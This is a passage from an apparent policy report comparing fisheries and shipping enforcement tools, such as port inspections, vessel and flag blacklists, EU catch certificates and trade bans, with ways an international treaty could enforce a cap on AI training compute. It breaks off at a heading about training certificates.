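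An owner can exploit the gap by switching a trawler to the flag of the country where it plans to land its fish. The trawler then arrives as a domestic vessel and may escape inspection under the Agreement. After the Agreement took effect, visits to parties' ports by vessels that had changed flag rose by 30% compared with 2010–2015. Some of these vessels had probably changed flag for ordinary reasons, such as a sale, so the figure does not show how many were avoiding inspection. Owners can also put a carrier and the trawlers it serves under the port state's flag, or use the flag of an overseas territory that the port state treats as its own.

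### Cloud companies and data-centre operators

The AI equivalent of a port would be something in a treaty state that a developer had to use even if it trained its model elsewhere. One candidate is the companies that rent out the computers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that these companies help governments enforce rules on AI, much as airlines check passengers' identities and banks watch for money laundering. They would protect models from theft, keep records of large customers, verify what those customers were doing and cut off any who broke the rules.

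An operator would check who the customer was, how much computation it used and whether it was training a model or running a finished one. Heim and colleagues think this is probably feasible with information that operators already collect, largely for billing and maintenance. Without access to the customer's code and data, an operator could not verify what data the model was trained on or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. Enforcing a compute cap would not require that much detail.

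For example, the run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would use about 1,300 H100s for 90 days, or 2.8 million chip-hours. At full speed in a 16-bit format, those chips would perform about 1.0 × 10^25 operations. The operator could tell from the bill alone that the customer might be exceeding the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. Data showing that the chips were busy half the time would lower the estimate to about 5 × 10^24.

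The customer could try to hide the run by moving the partly trained model from one operator to the next. To keep every session within the draft's thresholds, the customer would need about 41 operators, with the first supplying 10^24 FLOP and each later one 10^23. Each session would still be large enough to require approval. A shared register of large rentals could reveal the pattern, but only if operators reported to it more reliably than port states report their inspections.

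Refusal might cost the developer very little. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole run costs $5.6 million. If operators in treaty states refused the work and an operator in a state outside the treaty charged twice as much, the developer would pay an extra $5.6 million. Refusal would matter more for a run a hundred times larger, because there may be few operators outside the treaty with enough chips. Operators should also refuse before the run starts, because if they stop it halfway, the developer can continue elsewhere from its last saved copy.

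A more basic weakness is that developers can avoid this kind of checkpoint by training abroad. A trawler that has fished outside the rules still needs a port, but a developer that has rented machines in a country outside the treaty no longer needs a treaty state's cloud company for that training run. The check mainly stops developers that haven't yet gone abroad, and may give them a reason to go. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with less oversight.

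The United States has tried parts of the idea. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, directed cloud companies to report when foreign customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department's licensing rule of November 2026 is based on the customer's nationality, whereas a compute cap would also require the operator to check the size of the training run.

A developer with its own data centre has no outside operator that could refuse it service. Heim and colleagues would count such a company as its own compute provider, so it couldn't escape the rules by calling the work internal. Many leading developers own their data centres or have an exclusive partner, so exempting them would create a larger version of the gap the fishing treaty leaves for domestic vessels. But a company that reports on itself has a reason to lie, so a regulator would have to inspect the site, which it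 would have no right to do in a country that hasn't joined the agreement.

### Companies that host finished models

The other candidate is a company that hosts finished models for people to use or download. Some cloud companies do this, as do specialist sites such as Hugging Face, a large online library of models. Placing a model with a host in a treaty state is the closest thing to landing a catch. Heim and colleagues mention refusing to deploy an unlicensed model as one possible power for compute providers, but their main proposal does not cover services that offer only ready-made models.

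A host would have to rely mostly on documents, because it can't read the amount of training from the finished file. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The host can count N but not D. A model with 100 billion parameters passes 10^24 FLOP if the developer trained it on more than about 1.7 trillion tokens, and nothing in the file proves whether it did. The model's abilities might arouse suspicion, but as training methods improve, developers can lawfully reach the same abilities with less computation.

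The AI treaty could solve part of this problem by putting the burden of proof on the developer, as Article 11 of the fishing treaty puts it on a suspect vessel. A host would refuse any model without a certificate from recognised inspectors stating where it was trained and how many FLOP the training used. Very small models could be exempt, because one with a billion parameters would need to be trained on about 170 trillion tokens to pass 10^24 FLOP, far more than developers normally use.

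A developer could exploit even this exemption by training a large model illegally, using its answers to train a small one, and offering only the small one to the host. Fish traders do something similar when they mix illegal fish with legal fish and sell the whole batch under the legal fish's paperwork. Hosts would therefore have to ask where the training data came from as well as how much computation the developer used.

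How much a developer loses from refusal depends on how it hopes to benefit. If it sells to businesses that buy AI through their usual cloud company, it could lose many of those customers. If it gives the model away, it loses less, because users can copy the file from one another and a single host outside the treaty can supply people everywhere.

A developer with its own data centre in a non-party could avoid hosts altogether by running the model there and selling access over the internet. The extra distance would usually delay an answer by only a fraction of a second. The developer could also keep the model private and use it for research or financial trading. Unlike a fishing company, which earns nothing from its catch until someone lands it, the developer could profit from its model without ever moving it. To reduce its income from customers abroad, treaty states would have to regulate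 what their own residents and companies bought from it.

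## Blacklists of ships, companies and states

A port official or a cloud company must know who the suspects are to refuse them, and blacklists provide the names. Governments keep blacklists of fishing vessels, flags and whole states. Listing a vessel puts pressure on its owner, listing a flag puts pressure on the ship registry, and listing a state puts pressure on its government.

### How a vessel gets on a list, and off it

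Regional fisheries bodies list individual vessels. A member government nominates a vessel and sends evidence, such as photographs from a patrol aircraft. The body's secretariat puts the vessel on a draft list and notifies the flag state, which can contest the evidence or punish the owner itself. A compliance committee then draws up a provisional list, and the members adopt the final one, usually at their annual meeting. ISSF's *Combating IUU Fishing* (2014), a comparison of the bodies that manage tuna, found their procedures largely consistent. The bodies differed on which conduct counts as IUU fishing, how far they can act between meetings, and what members must do to a listed vessel.

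The South Pacific body, SPRFMO, can list a vessel for fishing without a nationality, using prohibited gear, or refuelling a vessel already on the list. According to Schatz and McCreath's *EEZ-adjacent distant-water fishing as a global security challenge* (2022), members must then withdraw any fishing licence, forbid their own vessels to help the listed vessel, refuse it entry to port except in an emergency, and ban imports of its catch if SPRFMO manages the species. They must also refuse the vessel their flag unless it meets certain safeguards.

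Committees review the lists every year. In the southern Indian Ocean, for instance, the regional body's compliance committee recommends to the member states which vessels to remove (SIOFA, 2026). According to Oceana, a conservation group, a vessel may stay listed unless someone takes effective action over the original offence or the vessel changes owner. An owner could use a sham sale to get a vessel removed, so fisheries bodies usually want proof that the old owner has no interest left in it.

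Many bodies also cross-list, meaning they copy one another's entries. The Antarctic body has a formal agreement to cross-list with three neighbours, but some bodies don't cross-list, so a vessel on one body's list may keep fishing in another's waters. Because of copying, a list's length can also overstate how many vessels that body listed itself. In 2022 ICCAT, which manages Atlantic tuna, counted about 161 vessels that the regional bodies had listed themselves. The Mediterranean body's November 2025 list has 201 numbered entries, many of them copied (GFCM 2025).

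Both figures are tiny compared with the world's fishing fleet. China's distant-water fleet alone has about 3,000 vessels. *Are RFMO IUU Vessel Lists Useful?* says that listing is complicated and the fisheries bodies add or remove only a few vessels a year, so the lists don't show how many vessels fish illegally. It says the lists are useful mainly as a public record of the worst offenders.

### Hull numbers

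A blacklist is only useful if officials can match its entries to the ships in port. SIOFA, the southern Indian Ocean fisheries body, listed the El Shaddai in 2020. According to SIOFA, the ship had previously been named Banzare, Steller No. 88 and Kinsho Maru No. 28, and had flown the flags of Japan, Panama and Saint Vincent before South Africa's, but its IMO number, 8025082, stayed the same.

The seventh digit of the number is a check against made-up numbers. It must match the last digit of the sum found by multiplying the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 respectively and adding the results. For the El Shaddai, the sum is 56 + 0 + 10 + 20 + 0 + 16 = 102, which ends in 2 and matches the ship's seventh digit. The check catches careless forgeries, but it doesn't catch an owner who uses another ship's real number.

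Some entries have no such number. SIOFA's July 2026 list identifies the Abishak Putha 3 by a nine-digit number in the format of a radio identity, which changes with the flag. The western Pacific tuna body's 2026 list still includes the Neptune, first listed in December 2010 after a complaint from France. WCPFC (2025) gives a registration number from Georgia, the vessel's former flag state, and describes its present flag as "unknown", so the vessel would be hard to recognise under a new name.

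TMT, a Norwegian organisation that tracks fishing vessels, merges all the regional lists on a public website. The website's details can be more recent than those on the official lists, because some bodies update their lists only once a year.

### What happened to listed vessels

The main study of listed vessels, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Port State Performance* (2015), presents older research that Pew first released while governments were still negotiating the Port State Measures Agreement. According to the trade newspaper IntraFish, the researchers looked for 176 listed vessels in five years of movement data and found only 55. They concluded that most blacklisted vessels were still operating and that port states complied poorly with their duties regarding those vessels. They also compared port visits before and after the north-east Atlantic fisheries body tightened its port rules in May 2007,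 and said the change had shifted the problem elsewhere.

The sightings don't support the conclusion that most vessels were still operating, since only 55 of the 176, less than a third, were sighted. The other 121 may have kept fishing under new names or with their transmitters off, but some may have sunk or been scrapped. The low number of sightings is still a serious finding, because a port can't turn away a vessel it doesn't recognise.

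### The white, grey and black lists of flags

Merchant ships are easier to follow, and port inspectors see enough of them to judge flag states statistically. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), the maritime authorities of Canada and most European coastal states inspect foreign ships in their ports. In 2025 they made 16,474 inspections and detained ships 688 times (4.18%), according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

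The Paris MoU sorts flags by comparing three years of detentions with a norm of 7%. If inspectors have made N inspections of a flag's ships, the limits are:

Black limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

White limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest go on the grey list. The square root measures how much the number of detentions would vary by luck. The factor 1.645 sets the margin so that a flag whose true detention rate is exactly 7% has only about a 5% chance of being put on the black list. For 1,000 inspections, the black limit is about 84 detentions and the white limit is about 56.

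The formula reproduces the limits in the annual report. These four flags show how it works for 2023–2025:

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | White limit | Black limit | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 408 | 476 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 369 | 433 | White |
| Sierra Leone | 172 | 10 | 6 | 18 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 4 | 15 | Black |

The norm is generous, because the average detention rate over those three years was 4.0%. Panama is on the white list with a rate of 5.9%, almost one and a half times the average. From July 2027 the Paris MoU will compare the inspection companies that certify ships with the actual average, and put those with at least twice the average rate in the lowest category. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* describes this as consistent with the new method for flags. If flags get the same rule, neither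 Panama nor Liberia would qualify for the top category on its 2023–2025 record.

### What a black flag costs

Blacklisting a flag first affects the owners of ships that fly it. Under the Paris MoU's points system, a ship with five points is high-risk. An oil tanker more than 12 years old already has three points, and a flag in the worse part of the black list adds the other two. According to the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, high-risk ships are due for inspection five to six months after the last one, standard ships after 10 to 12 months and low-risk ships after 24 to 36 months. Only ships under white-listed flags can qualify as low-risk.

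A ship can also lose access to the region's ports. Under the Paris MoU's *Refusal of Access (Banning) Procedure and Notification Checklist* (2020), a ship is banned after a third detention within 36 months if its flag is on the black list, or within 24 months if its flag is on the grey list. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second 12 and the third 24. Switching to a better flag after the latest detention doesn't cancel the ban, and any authority that learns of a change of name or company must report it. But to escape a permanent ban after the third ban, the owner has to move the ship to a white-listed flag and a manager with a good record. In that case reflagging improves safety, because the ship has to satisfy a stricter registry.

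Bans are rare. The Paris MoU imposed 45 from 2023 to 2025, 34 of them on ships under flags that are now on the black list.

### Whether registries have improved

Registries care about their ranking. Sierra Leone's registry boasted in *Sierra Leone Flag moves closer to Paris MoU White List* (Ship Management International) that four fewer detentions would have put it on the white list, which matches the formula. Panama was on the grey list from 2023, as Kaikoumu (2024) reported, but has since returned to the white list.

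The overall numbers have hardly moved in a decade, going by earlier figures from Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Approves New Performance Lists* (2015) and Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*:

| Period | White | Grey | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2014 | 43 | 19 | 10 |
| 2016–2018 | 41 | 18 | 14 |
| 2023–2025 | 40 | 19 | 10 |

The share of inspections that ended in detention rose from 2.94% in 2020 to 4.18% in 2025, which is also higher than before the pandemic. The Paris MoU found no single type of fault behind the rise.

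A flag's good ranking may also be weak evidence about its ships that don't call at the region's ports. Sierra Leone's ships had a detention rate of 5.8% in the Paris region but 13.6% in the Asia-Pacific, where the Tokyo MoU's *Flag Performance List* (2026) puts the flag in its lowest category. Paris MoU inspectors inspected ships from Gabon's fast-growing register only twice in 2025. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections in three years don't appear on the Paris lists. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, as many shadow-fleet tankers do.

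### Where expelled ships go

Panama has removed more than 650 vessels from its registry since 2019. One objection is that this improves Panama's record without improving the ships, because smaller registries take them in. Some ships may also return to Panama's registry. In Brunila's data on the Russian shadow fleet, at least 52 ships have Panama as both a past and a current flag, although a few of these could be errors in the records.

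Switching to one of these flags still causes trouble for an owner who needs European ports. In 2025, 34% of inspections of ships under Cameroon's flag led to detention, compared with 28% for Tanzania, 24% for Comoros and 5% for Panama. A ship that joins one of the first three registers is likely to face more frequent inspections and, after repeated detentions, a ban. Removals also concentrate the worst ships under a few flags, which makes them easier for inspectors to target. But neither effect applies to a tanker that loads in Russia, unloads in India and never enters a Paris MoU port. Governments would have to pressure every permissive registry at about the same time to stop such tankers from finding new flags.

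### Lists of states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, already puts that kind of pressure on governments over money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. More than 200 jurisdictions take part in its system. Assessors review each jurisdiction's laws and check whether they work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses can go on the "grey list", which means it has agreed to fix them under monitoring. The worst cases go on a black list, and the FATF asks all governments to treat business with those countries as high-risk or to take countermeasures. North Korea has been on the black list for years, although it isn't an FATF member.

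RUSI proposes adding ship registries to these reviews. FATF standards require states to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN has sanctioned over weapons of mass destruction, and to deny them services. A ship is an asset and registration is a service, so a state that registers a sanctioned North Korean ship is arguably failing the standards already. Assessors would examine whether the registry checks a ship's owners and insurance and whether its managers are fit for the job. They would also examine states like the United Arab Emirates, where private firms run registers for other countries.

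In 2024 a regional review body for Asia and the Pacific called the Marshall Islands' registry "well regulated" but found too little oversight of Nauru's and asked for an urgent review.

The proposal handles displacement well, because the next small registry would face the same review as the last. It also threatens trouble for a state's entire banking system, which a government earning a few tens of thousands of dollars a year from its register would be foolish to risk. But FATF obligations cover only UN sanctions, so a state could pass the review while registering tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of American or European ones. RUSI expects better checks on owners to make that harder too. The process is also slow, since a round of reviews takes years and a new registry can attract dozens of ships in months.

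### Listing data centres and chips

Suppose an AI treaty with a compute cap copied all these lists. The entries would differ in how well they could be pinned down:

| Entry | Identified by | How the target could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Address and power connection | Sell the site, or move the chips out |
| AI chip | Serial number or built-in key | Keep the chip where nobody checks it |
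| Company | Registration number and controllers | Refound the company under a new name |
| State | Its name | Cannot escape, but may accept the cost |

A list of data centres would stay accurate for longer than a list of trawlers, which can move and be repainted with new names. But it could be unfair. If the earlier example run, on about 1,300 H100s, took place in rented space at a site with 10,000 chips, banning business with the site would mostly hurt customers who had done nothing wrong.

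Listing individual chips would be more precise. Manufacturers would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and the treaty's inspectors would add the numbers of any chips used for a prohibited run to the blacklist. A printed number is as easy to remove as a ship's name, but the H100 also contains a unique secret cryptographic key that it can use to prove its identity to a distant computer, which is much harder to fake. Even so, nobody would check a chip's identity while it stayed in a closed building in a state outside the treaty. The listing would matter only when the chip came within reach of a treaty state, for example when the owner tried to sell it or send it for repair.

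Listing quickly would matter more than it does for fishing. A trawler that members list at their annual meeting loses all its later seasons, but the example training run takes 90 days, and the developer may need only one run. The treaty body would therefore need the power to list a site provisionally within days.

### Listing companies and the people behind them

A blacklisted developer could found a new company in a few days and move its contracts, code and staff there. A list of company names would go out of date faster than a list of ships, because a ship can still be identified by its hull after its name changes, and a company has no physical equivalent. Each entry should therefore also name the people who control the company, using the test of actual control described earlier, and should extend automatically to any new company they control.

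A developer might respond by putting a friend or a lawyer in charge. Inspectors could then check whether things that are harder to replace, such as the chips, senior engineers or training code, are still the same. As with a listed trawler, the new owner should have to prove that the previous owner has no remaining interest. A digital fingerprint of the model would be little help, because changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint.

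The list should include only the people who ordered or knowingly organised the run. Listing every engineer would punish junior staff who may not have known its total size, and would discourage them from reporting the run.

### Listing states that host prohibited training

The AI proposal closest to the FATF model is in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). They describe an organisation that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They name the FATF as one precedent, but doubt that the organisation could easily persuade states to take part or keep its standards up to date with the technology.

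Such an organisation couldn't use the Paris MoU's formula to grade states. The white limit is below zero for fewer than 50 inspections, and most countries have far fewer than 50 large data centres. A norm of 7% would also be far too lenient if a single prohibited run could do great harm. It would be better to judge a state by how it responds when inspectors notify it of a prohibited run. A state that stopped the run within, say, two weeks would stay off the lists. One that promised reforms would go on a grey list, and one that refused to act would go on a black list. The treaty states could also list a non-party as uncooperative, as the FATF does with North Korea.

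Choosing who decides which states to list is probably the hardest part. Under the consensus rule in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States or China could keep any friendly host off the list. A majority vote would remove the veto but might let a bloc of states list a rival for political reasons. As a compromise, technical inspectors could publish their findings before the vote, so that governments could ignore them only openly.

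Remote evidence would rarely be enough for a final listing. Inspectors could use satellite images, electricity consumption, chip sales and whistleblowers to find suspicious sites, but few sites would be hosting prohibited training, so many of those flagged could be false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 775 data centres host prohibited training, and that remote monitoring flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest. It would flag 9 sites correctly and about 38 wrongly, so roughly four in five accusations would be wrong. Even listings with photographs can contain mistakes. In 2026 a committee of the North Pacific fisheries body found that seven entries on its list carried pictures of legitimate, authorised Chinese vessels, and asked for their removal, according to NPFC (2026). Remote evidence should therefore justify a request to inspect and perhaps a short provisional listing.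 A final listing should require an inspection, or the host's refusal to allow one.

A wrongly listed state would also need somewhere to appeal. A shipping company can challenge a Paris MoU ban under the national law of the port state that imposed it, but a government is unlikely to accept the courts of a rival. The treaty could set up a panel of experts from states with no stake in the case, give it a deadline of perhaps 60 days, and let the listing lapse if the panel missed it. The accused state would have to show that a training run did not take place, which is difficult after the event. That would be much easier if its data centres had kept tamper-proof logs of their chips' activity, so governments worried about false accusations would have a reason to require them in advance.

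## Conditions for selling into a market

A country can't board a foreign trawler on the high seas or search a data centre abroad, but it can decide what its own residents and companies may buy. If it admits a product only when the seller can show how the product was made, the country gains some influence over work done under another state's authority. Such a condition reduces the gain G in the owner's calculation.

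The reduction depends on the importing country's share of the world's buying. The EU is the largest importer of fishery products, with 34% of world trade, according to the European Court of Auditors. World Fishing puts the value at €23 billion. The United States accounted for another 17% of the world's imports by value in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service, and has its own import monitoring programme, which doesn't cover all species.

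### One consignment at the EU border

Suppose a Spanish company buys 20 tonnes of frozen squid from a foreign trawler. Article 12 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1005/2008* (2008) bans imports of fish from illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. To make the ban workable, it requires the squid to have a catch certificate validated by the trawler's flag state, even if no one suspects the trawler of IUU fishing.

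That relies on the flag state's government, which may itself be the problem. Under the version of the regulation applied since January 2026, the European Union therefore accepts a flag state's certificates only if that state has formally notified the European Commission, the EU's executive, that it enforces fishing rules on its vessels and has an authority able to verify the certificates.

The importer submits the certificate at least three working days before the squid arrives. Since 10 January 2026 it has had to use CATCH, an EU-wide online system, according to the European Commission's *Illegal fishing*. CATCH keeps a running total for each certificate. If the importer has already brought in 15 tonnes on a certificate for 20, it can't use the same certificate for another 10. With paper certificates, an importer could present copies in several countries and exceed the certified amount without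 being caught, unless someone added up the imports.

Spanish officials check the documents according to risk. They must investigate further if they doubt the stamp or signature, or if someone has reported the trawler for suspected IUU fishing. They can open containers, examine the company's accounts and ask the flag state for help. The flag state has 15 days to answer, which can be extended by another 15, and the company pays to store the squid in the meantime.

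Officials can refuse the squid immediately if the certificate is missing, incomplete or doesn't match the goods, or if the trawler is on an illegal-vessel list. They can also refuse it if the flag state doesn't answer their inquiry in time or answers evasively, so shipowners lose sales when their registry ignores these inquiries. Spain may then confiscate the squid and destroy or sell it, and the importer may appeal.

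If a factory in a third country turns the squid into frozen rings first, the importer also needs a statement from the factory, endorsed by that country's authorities, linking the rings to the original certificates.

The checks vary a good deal between member states. The European Court of Auditors' *EU action to combat illegal fishing* (2022) called the control systems "partially effective" for this reason, and the Market Advisory Council (2025), which advises the EU on seafood markets, repeated the concern. An importer with doubtful fish can bring it in through a country that rarely checks closely. CATCH should help with duplicated certificates, but it can't detect a false statement that a flag state has validated.

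### Yellow cards and red cards

The EU deals with unreliable flag states through a separate procedure. The Commission looks at whether a country's vessels or nationals repeatedly fish illegally, whether its penalties take away the profit from doing so, and whether it answers requests to investigate. The Commission makes allowances for what a developing country's authorities can manage.

If the Commission finds serious failings, it sends the government a formal warning, known as a yellow card, with its reasons and evidence. The government can dispute them or propose a plan, and the Commission must give it a reasonable time to fix the failings. A yellow card doesn't restrict trade, as EUbusiness noted when Ecuador received one.

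If the government does too little, the Commission identifies the country as non-cooperating, known as a red card. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then decides by qualified majority whether to add the country to the EU's list. This means no single member can block a listing to protect a friendly country, whereas the United States or China could do so under the draft AI treaty.

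Member states must then refuse all fish caught by vessels flying the listed country's flag, even vessels that obeyed every rule. The ban can be limited to one stock or species if the failings concern only that one. EU companies may not buy vessels under the flag, and EU vessels may not switch to it. To get off the list, the country has to show that it has fixed the problem and that the improvement is likely to last.

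Between 2012 and January 2023, the Commission opened procedures against 27 countries and issued seven red cards, four of which were still unresolved, according to EUbusiness.

### Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia

The EU gave Thailand a yellow card on 21 April 2015. *Thailand's Progress in Combating IUU Fishing* (2016), from the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the faults the EU had found, including laws not designed to combat IUU fishing and poor systems for monitoring vessels and tracing fish. Thailand sold several hundred million euros' worth of seafood a year to the EU, so its government had good reason to take the warning seriously.

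Thailand rewrote its fisheries law, tracked vessels remotely and set up port inspections. Every fishing vessel above 30 gross tons had to report to a network of centres before and after each trip, according to The Maritime Executive. The EU withdrew its "yellow card" warning on 8 January 2019, according to the European Commission's *Commission lifts "yellow card" from Thailand for its actions against illegal fishing* (2019). The European Commission (2019) reported that Thailand's head of fisheries, Adison Promthep, told Euronews the card had been "like a wake-up call".

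Thailand made these changes without losing any trade to an EU ban. Their effect at sea is less certain. According to Stop Illegal Fishing (2019), Johnny Hansen of the International Transport Workers' Federation said that fishers still reported illegal fishing, labour abuse and debt bondage, and he questioned what data the Commission had used. The Environmental Justice Foundation, a campaign group, praised the port inspections but thought the fleet was still too large for the fish stocks.

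A warning can also last for years. Vietnam has had a yellow card since October 2017, partly because its penalties were ineffective, according to *Efforts to lift the EU's yellow card* (2025), a paper from the Dutch think tank HCSS. In 2026 its deputy prime minister was still calling removal of the card a particularly important political task (Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority* (2026)). Vietnam plainly cares about the EU market, but it has kept its access throughout.

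The EU banned fish from Belize, Cambodia and Guinea on 24 March 2014, as *EU slaps seafood trade ban on Belize, Cambodia, Guinea* (2014) reported. Belize was removed from the list within the year. Cambodia was still on it in January 2023, along with Comoros, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Cameroon, according to Africanews (2023).

The ban cannot have cost Cambodia much, if anything, in lost sales. In October 2025 its government was preparing for an EU audit that it hoped would lead to the country's first fish exports to the EU, according to The Star's *Capfish lays groundwork for Cambodia's first-ever fish exports to EU* (2025). The EU had helped pay for the six-year project to modernise the industry. The prospect of new sales may have given Cambodia more reason to cooperate than the ban did.

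The other three countries on the 2023 list have all served as flags of convenience. A government that earns fees from foreign shipowners and exports little fish has less to fear from an import ban than Thailand did. Cameroon registered another vessel from the illegal-vessel lists even after it was warned, according to EUbusiness.

The EU IUU Fishing Coalition (2022), a group of environmental organisations, studied the cards and concluded that they had reduced IUU fishing and led several countries to improve their laws and enforcement. The coalition campaigns for strong EU controls, so its conclusion warrants some caution. The legal reforms are easy to confirm, but the reduction in illegal fishing is much harder to establish, because vessels that leave a reformed flag may continue under another and because the Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, may explain part of any reduction.

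### Earlier bans on tuna and papers for toothfish

Import bans on fish caught under particular flags predate the EU's cards. In the early 1990s ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna body, introduced a document to accompany bluefin tuna in trade. Import records then showed how much bluefin came from vessels flagged to states that had never joined ICCAT. In 1996 its members agreed to ban bluefin imports from Belize, Honduras and Panama, and the bans took effect over the next two years. Japan, a member, bought most of the world's bluefin, so the vessels had few other places to sell.

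Panama joined ICCAT in 1998, and the members agreed to lift the ban against it the following year. Honduras joined in 2001 and Belize in 2005. The bans were probably one reason these states joined, though membership also gave them a claim to a quota. ICCAT had to keep extending its measures as the problem moved to other states. In 1999 it banned bluefin from Equatorial Guinea, which was already a member.

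CCAMLR, the Antarctic fisheries body, tried to track the fish rather than ban vessels by flag. Since 2000 its members have required toothfish to come with a catch document, which the flag state validates and officials certify at landing. States outside CCAMLR can take part in the scheme. The EU accepts recognised documents of this kind in place of its own certificate.

The scheme quickly ran into false claims about where fish were caught. Vessels declared surprisingly large catches from part of the western Indian Ocean just outside CCAMLR's waters, where its limits didn't apply and scientists doubted there were so many toothfish. The paperwork was complete, but the fish had probably been caught elsewhere. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to misreport a training run as just below the cap.

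### What trade law allows

Exporting countries can challenge import conditions at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The leading case began with a 1989 American law that restricted shrimp imports from countries whose boats didn't protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained that the United States was dictating how they should fish in their own waters.

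In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could protect turtles in this way, but ruled against how it had applied the law. Trade rules allow exceptions for conservation and for protecting life or health, as long as a country doesn't use them for "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" or disguised protectionism. American officials had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme that American boats followed, whatever the local conditions. They had negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the complainants, who got about four months to adapt while Caribbean countries got three years. They had also refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boats came from an uncertified country.

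The United States kept the law but applied it differently. It accepted other countries' programmes if they were comparably effective, and offered to negotiate a turtle agreement with the countries around the Indian Ocean. When Malaysia challenged the revised system, the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

A ban on AI models trained above a cap would have to meet similar conditions. A treaty state couldn't exempt its own developers' medical models and refuse equivalent foreign ones. It would need to offer membership on fair terms, warn a country before listing it, and explain its decisions. It would also be safer to let lawful developers in non-party countries prove that their own models complied.

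The legal basis would differ from the shrimp case, because AI isn't a natural resource to conserve. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, look instead to the exceptions for safety, life and health. A government relying on these may have to show that its ban is necessary. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass if they reduced the risk. They also point to the separate exception for essential security interests.

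The second of those considerations could be a problem, because an exporter could argue that stopping paid sales of a banned model contributes little to safety if anyone can download it.

### The EU AI Act and models trained abroad

The EU's AI Act already applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative inside it.

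The provider must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

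Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, these duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The copyright duty is a condition on selling in Europe that can affect how a company trains its models abroad. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, give the example of an American company that trains a model on a pirate website in Ukraine and then cannot sell it in the EU. They trace the rule to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and say that foreign companies must comply with it. But the code is voluntary, as they note elsewhere, and a company may show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties.

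The Act doesn't cap training. The example run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be below the threshold for systemic risk, so the developer could sell the model across the EU. But it would have to record the computation it used and give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies that sign the code agree to keep this documentation for ten years. If the EU joined a treaty with a compute cap, it could require the figure before a sale and refuse any model above the cap. It would still need someone other than the developer to check the figure.

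### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify if it had adopted minimum standards for civilian AI and could enforce them. Participating countries would then bar imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict chip exports to those countries.

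As an example of a standard, they suggest that a certified country should license models trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the same FLOP threshold, but for a ban instead of a licence. A data centre could not serve an unlicensed company, and national regulators would check that a training run took place on the hardware the developer had named.

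A developer could avoid the chip threshold by splitting the example run, which uses about 1,300 H100s, between two sites with 650 chips each. Neither site would need a licence. Communication between the sites would slow the run, but probably not enough to prevent it.

The most useful part of Trager and colleagues' proposal is that it makes applying the import and export restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified one could lose its own certificate. Governments often hesitate to punish another state because each would rather leave that to the others, but under this rule enforcement would happen unless governments organised to stop it. Trager and colleagues concede that the rule would make the agreement harder to start, and that the agreement could collapse if a few large markets left.

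Trager and colleagues support the idea with results from similar systems. The share of countries that complied with the recommendations of FATF, the money-laundering body, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is encouraging evidence that listing can change laws, but they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen.

Certification would also run into the problem the EU had in Cambodia. A country that rents computers to foreign developers may sell no AI products itself, so a ban on its AI exports wouldn't hurt it. The restrictions would have to cover its rental business. If treaty states forbade their own companies to rent computers in an uncertified country, its data centres could lose many of their lawful customers as well as the developer that broke the cap.

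A rule that covers "supply chains" would also be hard to enforce. A shoe company may use a foreign AI model to write its advertisements, and a customs officer can't detect this by inspecting the shoes. A workable rule would probably begin with the models and with products, such as medical devices, whose makers already have to submit detailed records.

### What a training certificate would state

A treaty state that wanted to check individual models would need something like a catch certificate. It might contain these entries:

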